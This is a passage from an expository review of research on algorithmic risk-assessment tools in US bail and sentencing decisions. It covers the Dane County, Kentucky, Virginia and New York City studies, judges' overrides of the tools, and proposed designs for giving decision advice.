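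The null result rules out a gain as large as the one in Kleinberg and colleagues' main simulation, where missed court dates fell by a quarter. In Dane County, a fall of a quarter would have been about seven percentage points, and the first year's interval allows a fall of at most 3.6. So a court cannot expect gains on that scale merely from giving a willing official a simple checklist. The trial does not show what would happen with a more accurate tool, a lower threshold for release, or a court that can detain people. It also provides little evidence about officials who are more sceptical or more obedient than Hanson.

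In January 2020, four years before its justice council heard the study's final results, Dane County began printing the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced the change in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* notes that the study found no harm from the tool either.

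Trials in other places could show how much of this is specific to one county. The Access to Justice Lab (2018) planned similar PSA trials in several Utah counties. It planned a different trial in Salt Lake County, where judges would also receive the defendant's answers to a pretrial interview in randomly chosen cases. That would test whether information beyond the criminal record helps a judge who already has a score. The Lab also arranged a trial in two Iowa counties. In 2024 Danser and colleagues were still investigating whether their two explanations held elsewhere, and promised to report the combined results to Dane County. In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi concluded that decision aids had so far produced "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

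## What changed when whole court systems adopted risk tools?

The Dane County trial mostly tested how one official responded to a tool. When a whole state adopts one, hundreds of judges receive it, including those who never wanted it, and researchers can follow them for years. But nobody randomises the cases, so researchers have to separate the tool's effects from everything else that changed at the same time. Kentucky adopted a tool for bail decisions and Virginia adopted one for sentencing. In both states the tool changed some decisions, judges often departed from its advice, and its influence faded.

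### Kentucky's 2011 law

Kentucky had used risk tools at bail since 1976. The version used in spring 2011 had 12 yes-or-no questions. For example, a pending case added seven points and a previous misdemeanour conviction two. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high.

In Kentucky, an officer from the state's pretrial agency phoned a judge within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival at the jail. The officer described the defendant and the alleged crime, and could mention the risk level. The judge then decided in a few minutes, without the defendant or a prosecutor on the call. The judge therefore could not observe the defendant's demeanour, which Kleinberg and colleagues suspected had misled judges in New York.

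In June 2011 a new law, House Bill 463, required judges to consider the risk level. It recommended releasing low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation had to give a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

Money bail is a serious obstacle in Kentucky because the state bans bail-bond companies, so defendants who cannot raise the sum themselves cannot pay a company to post it. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man who spent 83 days in jail before his trial because he could not pay the $7,500 bail a Kentucky judge set in 2018.

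Megan Stevenson published the first study of the Kentucky law in 2018. In the months after the law took effect, the share of defendants released without having to post money rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). The total number released rose much less, perhaps because some of the defendants released without paying would otherwise have found the money. Stevenson also found that missed court dates and new arrests increased.

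In Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations, releases could rise without an increase in misconduct. In Kentucky, both rose slightly, as one would expect if judges had become more willing to release defendants but no better at ranking them by risk.

By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial increase in release without money bail had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. This happened even though Kentucky had replaced its tool with a newer one, the PSA, in July 2013.

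### The same score with a recommendation attached

House Bill 463 did not change the risk formula but added advice about what to do with the result. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used this change to test whether a recommendation affects judges even when it contains no new information about risk. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, analysed more than 130,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, a period in which the formula stayed the same.

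The recommendation was far more lenient than the judges had been. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but before the law, judges had decided against money bail in only 32% of them. The legislature recommended release for scores below 14, whereas a cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. The formula would have worked with either cut-off, so the choice was a political decision about how many people to release.

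Why would judges take any notice? If a recommendation matters only as a clue to risk, they should not have, since they could already ask for the risk level. Albright's other explanation is that a recommendation changes who gets the blame. In this model, a judge compares two expected costs to their own reputation:

cost of release = Pr(misconduct) × blame for misconduct

cost of money bail = Pr(detention) × blame for detention

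Suppose a judge forecasts a 20% chance that a defendant will misbehave if released, and expects 10 units of blame if that happens. Money bail would have a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, for which the judge expects 3 units of blame. Weighted by these chances, the blame is 2 units for release and 1.5 for money bail, so the judge sets bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends release. The judge can point to the law if the defendant misbehaves, so the blame they expect for misconduct falls from 10 units to 6. The weighted blame for release falls to 1.2 units, and the judge releases the defendant, although their forecast is still 20%.

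Albright first compared low-risk and moderate-risk cases, which gained a recommendation, with high-risk cases, which did not. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general shift in judges' mood. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points more in the low-risk and moderate-risk group, an increase of roughly half from a starting rate of 31%.

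This figure could still include some effect of the risk level itself. Judges did not have to hear the level before the law, and some may have begun using it only afterwards. To separate the two, Albright looked at defendants close to the cut-offs between levels. A score of 13 and a score of 14 indicate almost the same risk, but after the law only the first came with a recommendation. The cut-off between low and moderate risk is a useful comparison because the label changes there and the recommendation does not. Albright estimated how much more often defendants just below each cut-off avoided money bail than those just above it:

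| Cut-off | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between moderate and high risk | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Between low and moderate risk | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Before the law, the low-risk label had about 80% of its later effect (7.9 / 9.9). Albright inferred that judges were already using the risk level in about 80% of cases. If so, the label's effect at the upper cut-off was at most 8.1 points (6.5 / 0.80). Judges who newly heard the label, in the other 20% of cases, could then account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points, which leaves 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation. Only 16% of defendants just above the cut-off avoided money bail, so the recommendation made avoiding it 30% to 40% more likely for defendants near the cut-off.

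The 80% is a rough estimate because it relies on less than three months of cases from before the law. If judges had been using the level in only half of cases, the label could explain the whole 6.2 points. Albright's other check is more reassuring. It looked at defendants who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had none of the tool's risk factors, so judges could easily see that they were low-risk without the tool. Their rate of release without money bail still rose by 14 to 15 points, from 66%.

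The recommendation evidently influenced judges in some way besides giving them information. It may have shielded them from blame, but this is less certain, because a judge might also follow a legislature's recommendation out of respect for the law. Albright offers some anecdotes about blame, including one about a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill. Critics pointed out that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. These anecdotes make the blame explanation plausible, but the Kentucky data don't measure what judges feared.

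Albright's findings affect how to read other studies of risk tools. Most courts introduce a score and a recommendation together, so researchers who find an effect cannot tell which one caused it. For example, Albright cites a study by David Hausman, who found that US immigration officers released half as many people after their risk tool stopped recommending release. The tool's risk scores changed at the same time, so the change in recommendations may not explain the whole drop.

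Albright measured only judges' decisions, so the study does not show whether the defendants who benefited came back to court. The data also end in 2013, before much of the decline that Stevenson reported.

### Black and white defendants with the same score

The recommendation helped white defendants more than Black defendants. Albright (2024), in an earlier version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimated that it raised release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, Black and white defendants in the low- and moderate-risk groups had fared about equally. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 points more likely to avoid money bail. The 2025 version leaves out the analysis by race.

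Most of the racial gap in the recommendation's effect came from differences between judges. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30% are. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. When the Black share of a judge's defendants was 10 points higher, the response was about 4 points weaker. When Albright allowed the response to vary by judge, three quarters of the gap disappeared, and the rest was no longer statistically significant.

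A judge who treated every defendant alike could therefore still have contributed to the statewide gap by ignoring the recommendation in a county with many Black defendants. Stevenson's results fit this account, since she found no remaining change in racial disparities once she allowed trends to differ between courts.

Supporters of automation could point out that, according to Albright's slides on the study, 94.8% of white defendants and 91.5% of Black defendants would have avoided money bail if the recommendation had decided every case, with money bail for everyone at high risk. After the law, 46% of white defendants and 36.7% of Black defendants did. Judges' discretion nearly tripled the racial gap, from 3.3 percentage points to 9.3. But automation would also have released about twice as many people without money bail, so a state would have to want that policy regardless of its effect on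 the racial gap. A stricter cut-off would have released fewer people and might have produced a larger gap, because Black defendants had higher scores on average.

### Virginia's sentencing tool

In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk assessments to its advisory sentencing guidelines. For people convicted of non-violent felonies, the guidelines recommended diversion, meaning a punishment other than jail or prison, if the person's risk score was low. For sex offenders, a high score raised the top of the recommended sentencing range.

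In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the tool, but they found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. Their 2019 working paper describes in more detail how this happened.

To see whether judges used the scores, the researchers compared people on either side of a cut-off, much as Albright did. Non-violent offenders whose scores just qualified them for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The advice clearly affected sentencing, but fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion received it.

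A comparison at the cut-off shows whether the recommendation has an effect, but not whether the state sends fewer people to prison overall. To measure the statewide effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible offenders before and after the assessment was introduced. The overall incarceration rate for non-violent offenders did not change. Low scorers received shorter sentences and high scorers longer ones, and the two effects cancelled out.

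If the scores had helped judges choose better, this reshuffling should have reduced crime, because the people incarcerated would have been more likely to reoffend than those they replaced. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did, and they considered several possible reasons.

Judges did not want to jail young people. Age is among the best predictors of crime, so defendants under 23 had high risk scores, but judges often treated youth as a reason for mercy and overruled the tool. Relative to older defendants, young defendants became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated after courts adopted the tool, and their sentences became 12% longer. The researchers estimate that these increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53% if judges had followed every recommendation.

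Around the cut-offs, incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. The data therefore did not support another possibility, that prison made high-risk people more likely to offend later and so offset the crimes it prevented while they were inside.

The forecasts were also weak. Even the researchers' own model explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending (its R²). This is less bad than it sounds, because R² can be low even when a tool accurately estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose a perfectly calibrated tool gives 60 defendants a 15% risk and 40 defendants a 40% risk. Its R² is only 0.08, though the second group's risk is more than twice the first's. Virginia's scores were weaker than that but still sorted many people by risk. Stevenson and Doleac could not tell how much of the information in the scores the judges already had.

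Judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The researchers took this as a sign that judges had not found them useful. Kentucky saw a similar decline, although judges there had a recommendation from the legislature and very little time to think about each case.

The state wanted the tool for sex offenders to lengthen sentences for those at high risk, and the guidelines allowed the score to increase the recommended range but not reduce it. Yet incarceration rates and sentence lengths fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political protection for a lenient sentence. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s. In interviews, judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than jailing someone who would not have. This is close to Albright's account of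 Kentucky, and here too the data show that sentences changed but not why.

Virginia's statewide figures showed no clear change in racial disparities, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. The racial gap did grow in the courts where judges responded most to the tool. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges in those courts were also more likely to be lenient to a high-scoring white defendant than to a Black defendant with the same score. In Kentucky, by contrast, the gap grew because judges with many Black defendants used the tool less, so a court cannot assume that either more or less compliance will reduce disparities.

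### Why sentencing is a harder test

A sentence, unlike bail, is partly a punishment, and many judges consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same act. A judge who releases the 19-year-old may know that the risk is high, so counting that decision as a failed prediction would be omitted payoff bias. Virginia's disappointing results are therefore weaker evidence about whether judges can use a forecast than the same results from bail hearings would be.

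Stevenson and Doleac think the problem extends to bail, since judges there may be just as reluctant to jail teenagers. If so, Kleinberg and colleagues counted some deliberately lenient decisions as mistakes and overestimated what better prediction could achieve. The objection is fair but probably explains only part of New York's results. One version of Rambachan and Ludwig's test allowed judges to weigh a defendant's age and race in any way they liked, and at least a fifth of the busiest judges still failed it.

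Reoffending after a sentence is also harder to study than misconduct before trial. A bail case usually ends within months, and researchers then know whether the defendant came to court. A sentence, however, can keep someone in prison for most of the study period. Stevenson and Doleac did not measure reoffending by sex offenders because most were still in prison when the data ended.

### New York City

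In November 2019, with help from a University of Chicago research centre, New York City introduced a tool that recommended release more than twice as often as the old checklist. As in Kentucky, officials used a new recommendation to ask judges for much more leniency, but New York also changed the formula.

Judges' decisions introduced a small racial gap that the tool's recommendations did not have. The tool's effect on the number of people in jail is much harder to measure. The state's mandatory-release law took effect in January 2020, only two months after the tool was introduced, and in March the pandemic disrupted the courts and gave officials a strong reason to release people from jail. A comparison of 2019 with 2020 would therefore combine the effects of the tool, the law and the pandemic.

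The new law also left judges with fewer and mostly more serious cases. A tool that recommends release for about 84% of all defendants may recommend it much less often for defendants in these cases. To isolate the effect of the tool's recommendations, researchers could compare defendants whose scores fall just above and just below a threshold in the same months, because the law and the pandemic would have affected both groups alike. This comparison would measure the effect of a recommendation near the threshold, as in Kentucky, but not the effect of introducing the tool.

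### Pooling the studies

In 2019, the psychologist Jodi Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 studies of risk tools and found less incarceration where courts used them, with an odds ratio of 0.63. If a court had been jailing 40 of every 100 defendants, that ratio would lower the odds of jail from 0.67 (40 to 60) to 0.42, or about 30 defendants in every 100. This would be a large fall, but they rated the strength of the evidence as low.

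The main difficulty in measuring a risk tool's effect is that courts seldom adopt one without changing something else. Officials often introduce a tool because they already want to jail fewer people, and they may hire new staff, lower bail amounts or put pressure on judges in the same year. Anyone who simply compares outcomes before and after adoption will attribute the effects of all these changes to the tool.

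The mix of defendants can change as well. Kentucky's law ran to about 150 pages, and one part required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. If a court releases 30 of 40 people on minor charges and 20 of 60 on serious charges, its release rate is 50%. If the police then stop arresting the first group, the rate drops to 33%, even though the judges decide each remaining case as before. To deal with this, Albright left out every offence the citation rule covered.

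A comparison group, such as Kentucky's high-risk defendants, lets researchers account for changes that affect everyone equally, but not for other changes that affect only the people who get the new advice. If a court introduces a score, a recommendation and a duty to explain overrides on the same day, the comparison measures only their combined effect. Researchers could separate the effect of the score from that of the recommendation in Kentucky only because the state had introduced them at different times.

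Dyevre and Shahvaroughi concluded that the effects were modest, based partly on a 2024 synthesis by Lawson and colleagues. Any such pooled result depends on when each study ended. A study of Kentucky that ended in late 2011 would have found a 13-percentage-point increase in releases without money bail, while one that measured the same thing in 2016 would have found less than half that increase.

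## When judges overrule the tool, are they right?

Judges in Kentucky and Virginia often departed from the tool's advice, but statewide trends cannot show whether they were right to. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared judges who had a tool's advice with the tool alone. They estimated that 90% of the judges in one American city did worse than the tool when they overruled it, and the other 10% did better. The 2025 version, in the *Review of Economic Studies*, also gives the 90% figure.

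### The city and its tool

The researchers describe the city only as large, mid-Atlantic and one of the first in the country to adopt a pretrial risk tool. Its tool, like the PSA, is a points system that gives defendants one score from 1 to 6 for failure to appear and another for new arrests. It recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 for new arrests and release for everyone else, often with regular check-ins. The study covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020.

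| | Defendant went free | Defendant stayed in jail |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release | 28,208 | 3,784 |
| Tool recommended detention | 3,142 | 2,721 |

Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' study, someone who posted bail counts as released. Judges had set money bail for 82% of the people released against a recommendation to detain, and some judges may have expected the amount to keep them in jail.

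The judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report. The report gave the tool's scores and recommendation, along with facts the tool did not use, such as a description of the charge, whether the defendant had a home or a telephone, and any warnings from pretrial staff. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail, generally for less than five minutes, and the judge seldom asked a question. The researchers could therefore read most of the information that the judges had and the tool did not use.

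### Why counting failures is not enough

Of the people whom judges released against the tool's advice, 29% committed pretrial misconduct, compared with 14% of those released in line with it. This gap shows that the tool can distinguish riskier defendants from safer ones, but not that the judges were wrong to overrule it. A judge could accept the tool's forecast completely and still think that a 29% risk does not justify jail. The figures also leave out the people whom judges jailed against the tool's advice.

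To find out whether judges predict better or worse than the tool, the researchers had to remove the effect of how much risk each judge tolerates. They did this by moving the tool's cut-off until it would release the same share of defendants as the judge. They then calculated

Δ = M(judge) − M(tool)

M(judge) is the share of the judge's released defendants who commit misconduct, and M(tool) is the share who would have done so if the tool had chosen the same number of defendants to release. A positive Δ means the judge's overrides make decisions less accurate.

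Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 800 people. The tool would also release 800 people, 750 of them the same. The judge therefore releases 50 people whom the tool would detain, and detains 50 whom it would release. If 30% of the first group commit misconduct, releasing them adds 15 cases of misconduct. If 20% of the second group would have committed misconduct, detaining them prevents 10. The overrides add five cases overall, so Δ is 5/800, or about 0.6 percentage points. They increase misconduct even though the judge might remember that 35 of the 50 people released against the tool's advice behaved well. They would have reduced it only if more than 30% of the people detained against the tool's advice would have committed misconduct.

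Suppose another judge releases the tool's 800 and also the next 50 people in its ranking. If 30% of those 50 fail, this judge's decisions lead to 15 more failures, but Δ is zero, because the tool would have released the same 850 people with a looser cut-off. This judge accepts more risk than the tool's designers but agrees with its ranking of who is risky.

### Estimating what the tool would have achieved

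The selective labels problem arises here too. The tool would have released 50 people whom the judges jailed, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. As in New York, a defendant's judge depended on who was on duty, so judges working comparable shifts should have seen similar defendants.

The researchers needed to estimate how often defendants would commit misconduct if the tool released, for example, the safest 70% of them. They used Arnold and colleagues' method from New York, extending a trend line across the judges to an imaginary judge who released that whole group, and repeated this at nine cut-offs. The estimated misconduct rate was 11.5% if the tool released the safest 69% of defendants, 13.8% at the city's own cut-off and 14.7% if everyone was released.

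The results depend heavily on these lines. Without any assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. But the lines did not have to extend far, because at the lower scores there was generally at least one judge who had released everybody. In one check, the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed that everyone beyond that point would commit misconduct. Even then, 87% of the judges did worse than the tool.

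### How much accuracy did the overrides cost?

Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the tool had made the decisions at the judges' release rates, with a standard error of 0.5. The researchers estimate that automated decisions would have prevented about 300 offences a year without jailing more people. The tool was not especially sophisticated, and a model like Kleinberg and colleagues', using the same facts, would have lowered misconduct by another 0.4 points.

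Before correction for chance, 76% of the judges had a higher misconduct rate than the tool. Many judges had heard too few cases for a reliable estimate, and some who seemed to beat the tool had probably been lucky. Correcting for this raised the share to 90%. The remaining 10% would be about six judges, but the data are too noisy to identify them.

Even so, the differences between judges were not all luck. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges who appeared one point worse than the tool in the earlier half were, on average, 0.69 points worse than it in the later half.

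The working paper's most surprising claim is that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that judges did worse than the tool. An estimated 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released, but 15.9% of those whom judges actually released did so. If both figures are right, only about 9% of the people in jail would have committed misconduct if released, so judges would have been jailing the safer defendants. But if the 14.7% is too low by one standard error, the figure for people in jail rises to about 15%, close to that for the people released. In other reasonable analyses, the share of judges who did worse than chance ranged from 41% to 92%, while the share who did worse than the tool stayed between 87% and 98%.

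### What do the better judges do differently?

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a weaker group of 43, each with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the tool, and a stronger group of the other 19. Only 10% of the judges beat the tool, so the stronger group must include some who did not. On average, misconduct was 1.5 points lower than under the tool for the stronger group and 3.5 points higher for the weaker one. These averages probably exaggerate the gap between the groups, because the researchers compared the judges on the same results they had used to sort them.

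The two groups overruled the tool about equally often and at similar scores. They also treated the facts the tool used similarly. For example, both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release a defendant on probation or parole than another defendant with the same score, although the score already accounted for probation and parole.

The groups differed in how they used private information, meaning whatever a judge knew that the tool did not use. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, the researchers built models that copied each group's habits from the recorded facts alone. Both copies did slightly worse than the tool. The stronger judges beat their copy by 1.7 points, while the weaker judges did 2.8 points worse than theirs. In New York, the average judge also did worse than the copy. The two groups' results suggest that even where this is true of the average judge, a minority may learn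 something useful from what the tool leaves out.

The written reports give some clues to what that might be. The table shows how each detail changed the chance of release, in percentage points, among defendants with the same score and similar records:

| Detail in the report | Stronger judges | Weaker judges |
|---|---|---|
| Address in another state | −3.3 | −9.1 |
| No telephone | −6.4 | −9.6 |
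| Violent charge involving an adult victim | −4.4 | −2.0 |
| Warning from pretrial staff, such as a threat to a victim | −0.5 | +2.3 |

The weaker judges held an out-of-state address or a missing telephone against defendants more than the stronger judges did, though neither predicted misconduct particularly well. They also gave too little weight to violent charges and staff warnings, which were better predictors. But the differences between the two groups are small, and the one for telephones could be due to chance. Adding such details to the copies also explained almost none of the stronger judges' advantage, so most of the reason they did better remains unknown.

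The weaker judges were 10 percentage points more likely than the stronger ones to set money bail for defendants with the same score. Setting bail requires a judge to guess what the defendant can pay, and the report did not cover finances. The stronger judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. If these measures prevent misconduct, part of the stronger judges' advantage comes from the measures rather than from better choices about whom to release.

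Weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant before them. Sometimes a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a killing, a rape or another serious violent crime while free awaiting trial, usually after release by a different judge. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by an average of 5.6 percentage points, while the stronger judges' rate barely changed. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, shows the weaker judges' rate down by about 12 points in the second shift. Across all judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one for white defendants. The share of released defendants who committed misconduct did not measurably fall, although it should have if the judges had become stricter with the right people. This estimate is imprecise,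 however.

Twenty-eight of the judges completed a survey about how they decide whether to set bail. The stronger judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones said they gave more to race. The sample is small, and the judges answered at least a year after the last case in the study. Experience, political party and past work as a prosecutor did not predict how well a judge did. Former police officers did worse than other judges, with misconduct among their defendants about 2.5 points higher relative to the tool.

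Judges in this city usually decided before they saw the defendant, so the main problem cannot be the one Kleinberg and colleagues suspected, that judges trust impressions such as eye contact too much. Judges can evidently also be misled by a line in a report or by a case from the day before.

### Could the judges have had other aims?

A judge who overrules the tool for a good reason other than predicted misconduct would look inaccurate in this study. The law in this city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and officials told them so. Judges may still have had other priorities, and Angelova and colleagues tested for several.

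The tool did better than 94% of judges when the researchers counted only violent arrests, though judges should do well by that measure if they accept more missed court dates in order to prevent violence. It did better than 76% of judges on missed court dates alone, and 91% when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society.

The weaker judges were not sacrificing accuracy to treat racial groups more equally. About a third of the judges had a smaller gap in release rates than the tool did between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, but judges with smaller gaps were more likely to be in the stronger group.

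Another possibility is that judges are deliberately lenient towards some groups, such as the young, as Stevenson and Doleac found in Virginia's sentencing. To allow for this, the researchers compared judges with the tool within each group. If a judge releases 95% of defendants aged 25 or under, the tool must also release 95% of them, so leniency doesn't count against the judge. Even so, 84% of the judges did worse than the tool for these young defendants. The share was at least 74% in every group, whether the researchers divided defendants by age, race, education or the seriousness of the charge.

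These tests cannot detect mercy shown for reasons outside the data, such as a defendant's children. Judges surely do show such mercy, but it would have to be common among most of them, and important enough to justify more violent crime, to explain the main result.

Judges also have some less admirable aims, and whether they override the tool can depend on their own careers as well as on the defendant. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

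The data scientist Cathy O'Neil raised a broader objection in a Courthouse News interview about a different study of judges and algorithms. She argued that when to jail people is a philosophical and political question. The equal-release-rate comparison doesn't answer that question, because it keeps the number of people each judge releases the same and tests only whether they are the right ones.

### Advice or automation?

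In this city, the tool alone would have been more accurate on average than judges who had seen its advice. The advice may still have improved the judges' decisions.

Judging by the study's figures, letting the best judges keep their discretion would probably add only a small benefit. Replacing all 62 judges with the tool would lower misconduct by 2.4 points. The 19 stronger judges handled about a fifth of the cases, so replacing only the other 43 would lower it by about 2.7. To gain the extra 0.3 points, the court would also have to know which judges to exempt, and the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify them. Judges could contribute more if researchers worked out what the stronger ones notice and added it to the tool.

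In Dane County, by contrast, the commissioner seems to have done better than the tool. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA alone would have led to needless cash bail more often than his decisions did. But they did not compare the two at the same rate of cash bail, so his advantage may have come from a better threshold. A judge can be worse than a tool at ranking defendants by risk and still better than its designers at deciding how many to detain. A court that automated these decisions would gain from the tool's ranking only if someone also set the threshold well.

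An average can also miss rare cases where an override matters a lot. An earlier draft of the bail study, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), cites research on a child-abuse hotline whose staff were more likely to overrule a risk score when the software had calculated it wrongly. The staff provided some protection against a malfunction, but catching errors is a different skill from predicting better than a working tool. The draft also cites a hiring study in which managers who often overruled a test's advice ended up with worse employees.

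These findings come from one city, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that evidence on when overrides help or harm is still limited. Judges who question defendants might learn more than these judges did, or the answers might mislead them. The city's procedure also weakens one principled argument for keeping a judge, that a defendant can explain a missed court date to someone with the power to give it less weight. A defendant has little chance to do that when the judge has already decided.

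## How can advice be designed to improve decisions?

Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city made worse decisions when they overruled the tool. A court cannot easily replace its judges, but it can change which cases they see advice in, what the advice recommends, and what happens to a judge who departs from it. Researchers have proposed designs for each, but so far they have tested them on online workers or worked them out from theory and old court records. The best evidence from real cases is about a different kind of help, text messages that remind defendants of their court dates.

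### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

Courts that use a risk tool usually give the judge a score in every case. Noti and Chen (2022) questioned this practice in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*. They revisited an experiment by Green and Chen in which people estimated a defendant's risk, saw a risk tool's estimate, and could then revise their own. In 36% of cases, the person's first estimate was closer than the tool's to what the defendant did. In about a third of those cases, people made their estimate worse after seeing the tool's.

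Noti and Chen's alternative adds a second program that decides when to show the person the tool's estimate. The person first reads about the defendant and gives an estimate, and the tool calculates its own. The second program then uses the description and both estimates to predict whether the tool's estimate is better than the person's. If so, the person sees the tool's estimate and may revise their own. Otherwise the person's first estimate stands.

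To train this second program, the researchers used 6,250 estimates that 250 people had made without advice. All the defendants had been free before trial, so their behaviour was on record. Noti and Chen labelled a case "advise" if the tool's estimate had been closer to the outcome, which was true of only a third of the cases, and "do not advise" otherwise. They then recruited 1,096 people online, who each assessed 50 defendants:

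| When people saw the tool's estimate | Cases where showing or withholding it was right | Average score | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.5% | 0.719 | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| Always, after a first answer | 42.0% | 0.770 | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| At random | 58.4% | 0.755 | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| When the second program predicted it would help | 74.1% | 0.781 | 22.9% | 51.4% |
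| Exactly when it was closer to the outcome | 100% | 0.825 | 19.6% | 37.5% |

The score is the one Green and Chen used, 1 − (p − y)², and for the error rates, any estimate above 30% counts as "high risk". The tool alone scored about 0.80. No court could achieve the results in the last row, because that requires knowing in advance what the defendant will do, but the row shows how much improvement a better second program might bring.

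People with selective advice did slightly better than people who always received it. Noti and Chen describe the selective-advice group as on a par with the tool, partly because it beat the tool on a second measure, 1 − |p − y|. That measure is a poor guide because about 33% of the defendants broke the terms of release, so answering "0%" every time would have scored 0.67, higher than any group in the experiment. Even on the first measure, people with selective advice did only about as well as someone who answered "30%" every time.

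The training labels may also have biased the program towards leniency. Suppose the tool correctly puts a defendant's risk at 30% and the person says 10%. Seven times out of ten the defendant behaves, so the person's estimate is closer to the outcome and the program learns to withhold the tool's correct estimate. If the person says 50%, the tool is closer seven times out of ten, and the program learns to show its estimate. Most defendants have a risk below 50%, so the program probably learned mainly to correct people who overestimated risk. This would explain why selective advice produced far fewer false positives than constant advice but more false negatives. A court might prefer that balance of errors, but it should make the choice openly.

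The experiment also suggests that people pay more attention to advice when they see less of it. Among people shown advice at random, those who happened to see less of it gave it more weight (a correlation of −0.29). When the tool's number differed from their own, people who received selective advice adopted its exact number 74% of the time, compared with 31% for those who always saw advice. Other differences between the groups could have contributed to this gap. If judges respond the same way, constant advice could be one reason the tools in Kentucky and Virginia lost influence.

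People who always saw the tool's estimates also began to imitate them. The tool never predicted a risk of zero, and these people almost never did either. People without advice answered "0%" in 10.5% of cases and were unusually accurate when they did. People who received selective advice answered "0%" in 11.0% of cases.

Selective advice might work better with judges than with online workers. A judge's first estimate can reflect things the file leaves out, and the second program could learn when that estimate is reliable. But judges would have to give a numerical estimate in every case, in hearings that last a few minutes. The program would also need outcomes for jailed defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues' "driver assist" warning would be easier to introduce, because it depends only on the defendant's predicted risk and whether the judge is about to release them.

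### Recommending what the judge does not already know

A program that makes the best decisions on its own may not give the best advice. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024, revised November 2026) tested this with an imaginary hiring task. The 1,083 participants, recruited online, each considered 25 applicants and decided whether to hire each one. They could see which job an applicant wanted but not the applicant's personality type, while the program could see the type but not the job. All the engineers were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of those in communications. Someone who made perfect use of either fact alone would have been right 76% of the time.

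One version of the program recommended the decision that was right for most applicants of each personality type. Another did the same but left engineers out of the calculation, on the assumption that people would hire them anyway. The two versions disagreed about only one personality type, in which most applicants were good only if engineers were counted.

People were right 69.5% of the time without advice, 76.2% with the first version and 81.6% with the second. The second version would have made worse decisions than the first on its own, but people using it did better than people or any program could alone. McLaughlin and Spiess also tried versions that gave no recommendation for some types. One of these would have been best for a perfectly rational person, but real people did no better with it than with the simpler rule.

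Developers usually judge a bail tool by how well it ranks all defendants, including the many whom judges already handle well. McLaughlin and Spiess propose "learning from mistakes" instead. A designer studies the decisions people make without advice and recommends the opposite only for kinds of cases where reversing those decisions would help on average. Applied to bail, the rule would recommend jail for defendants with recorded facts x if

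Pr(misconduct | released without advice, x) > c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

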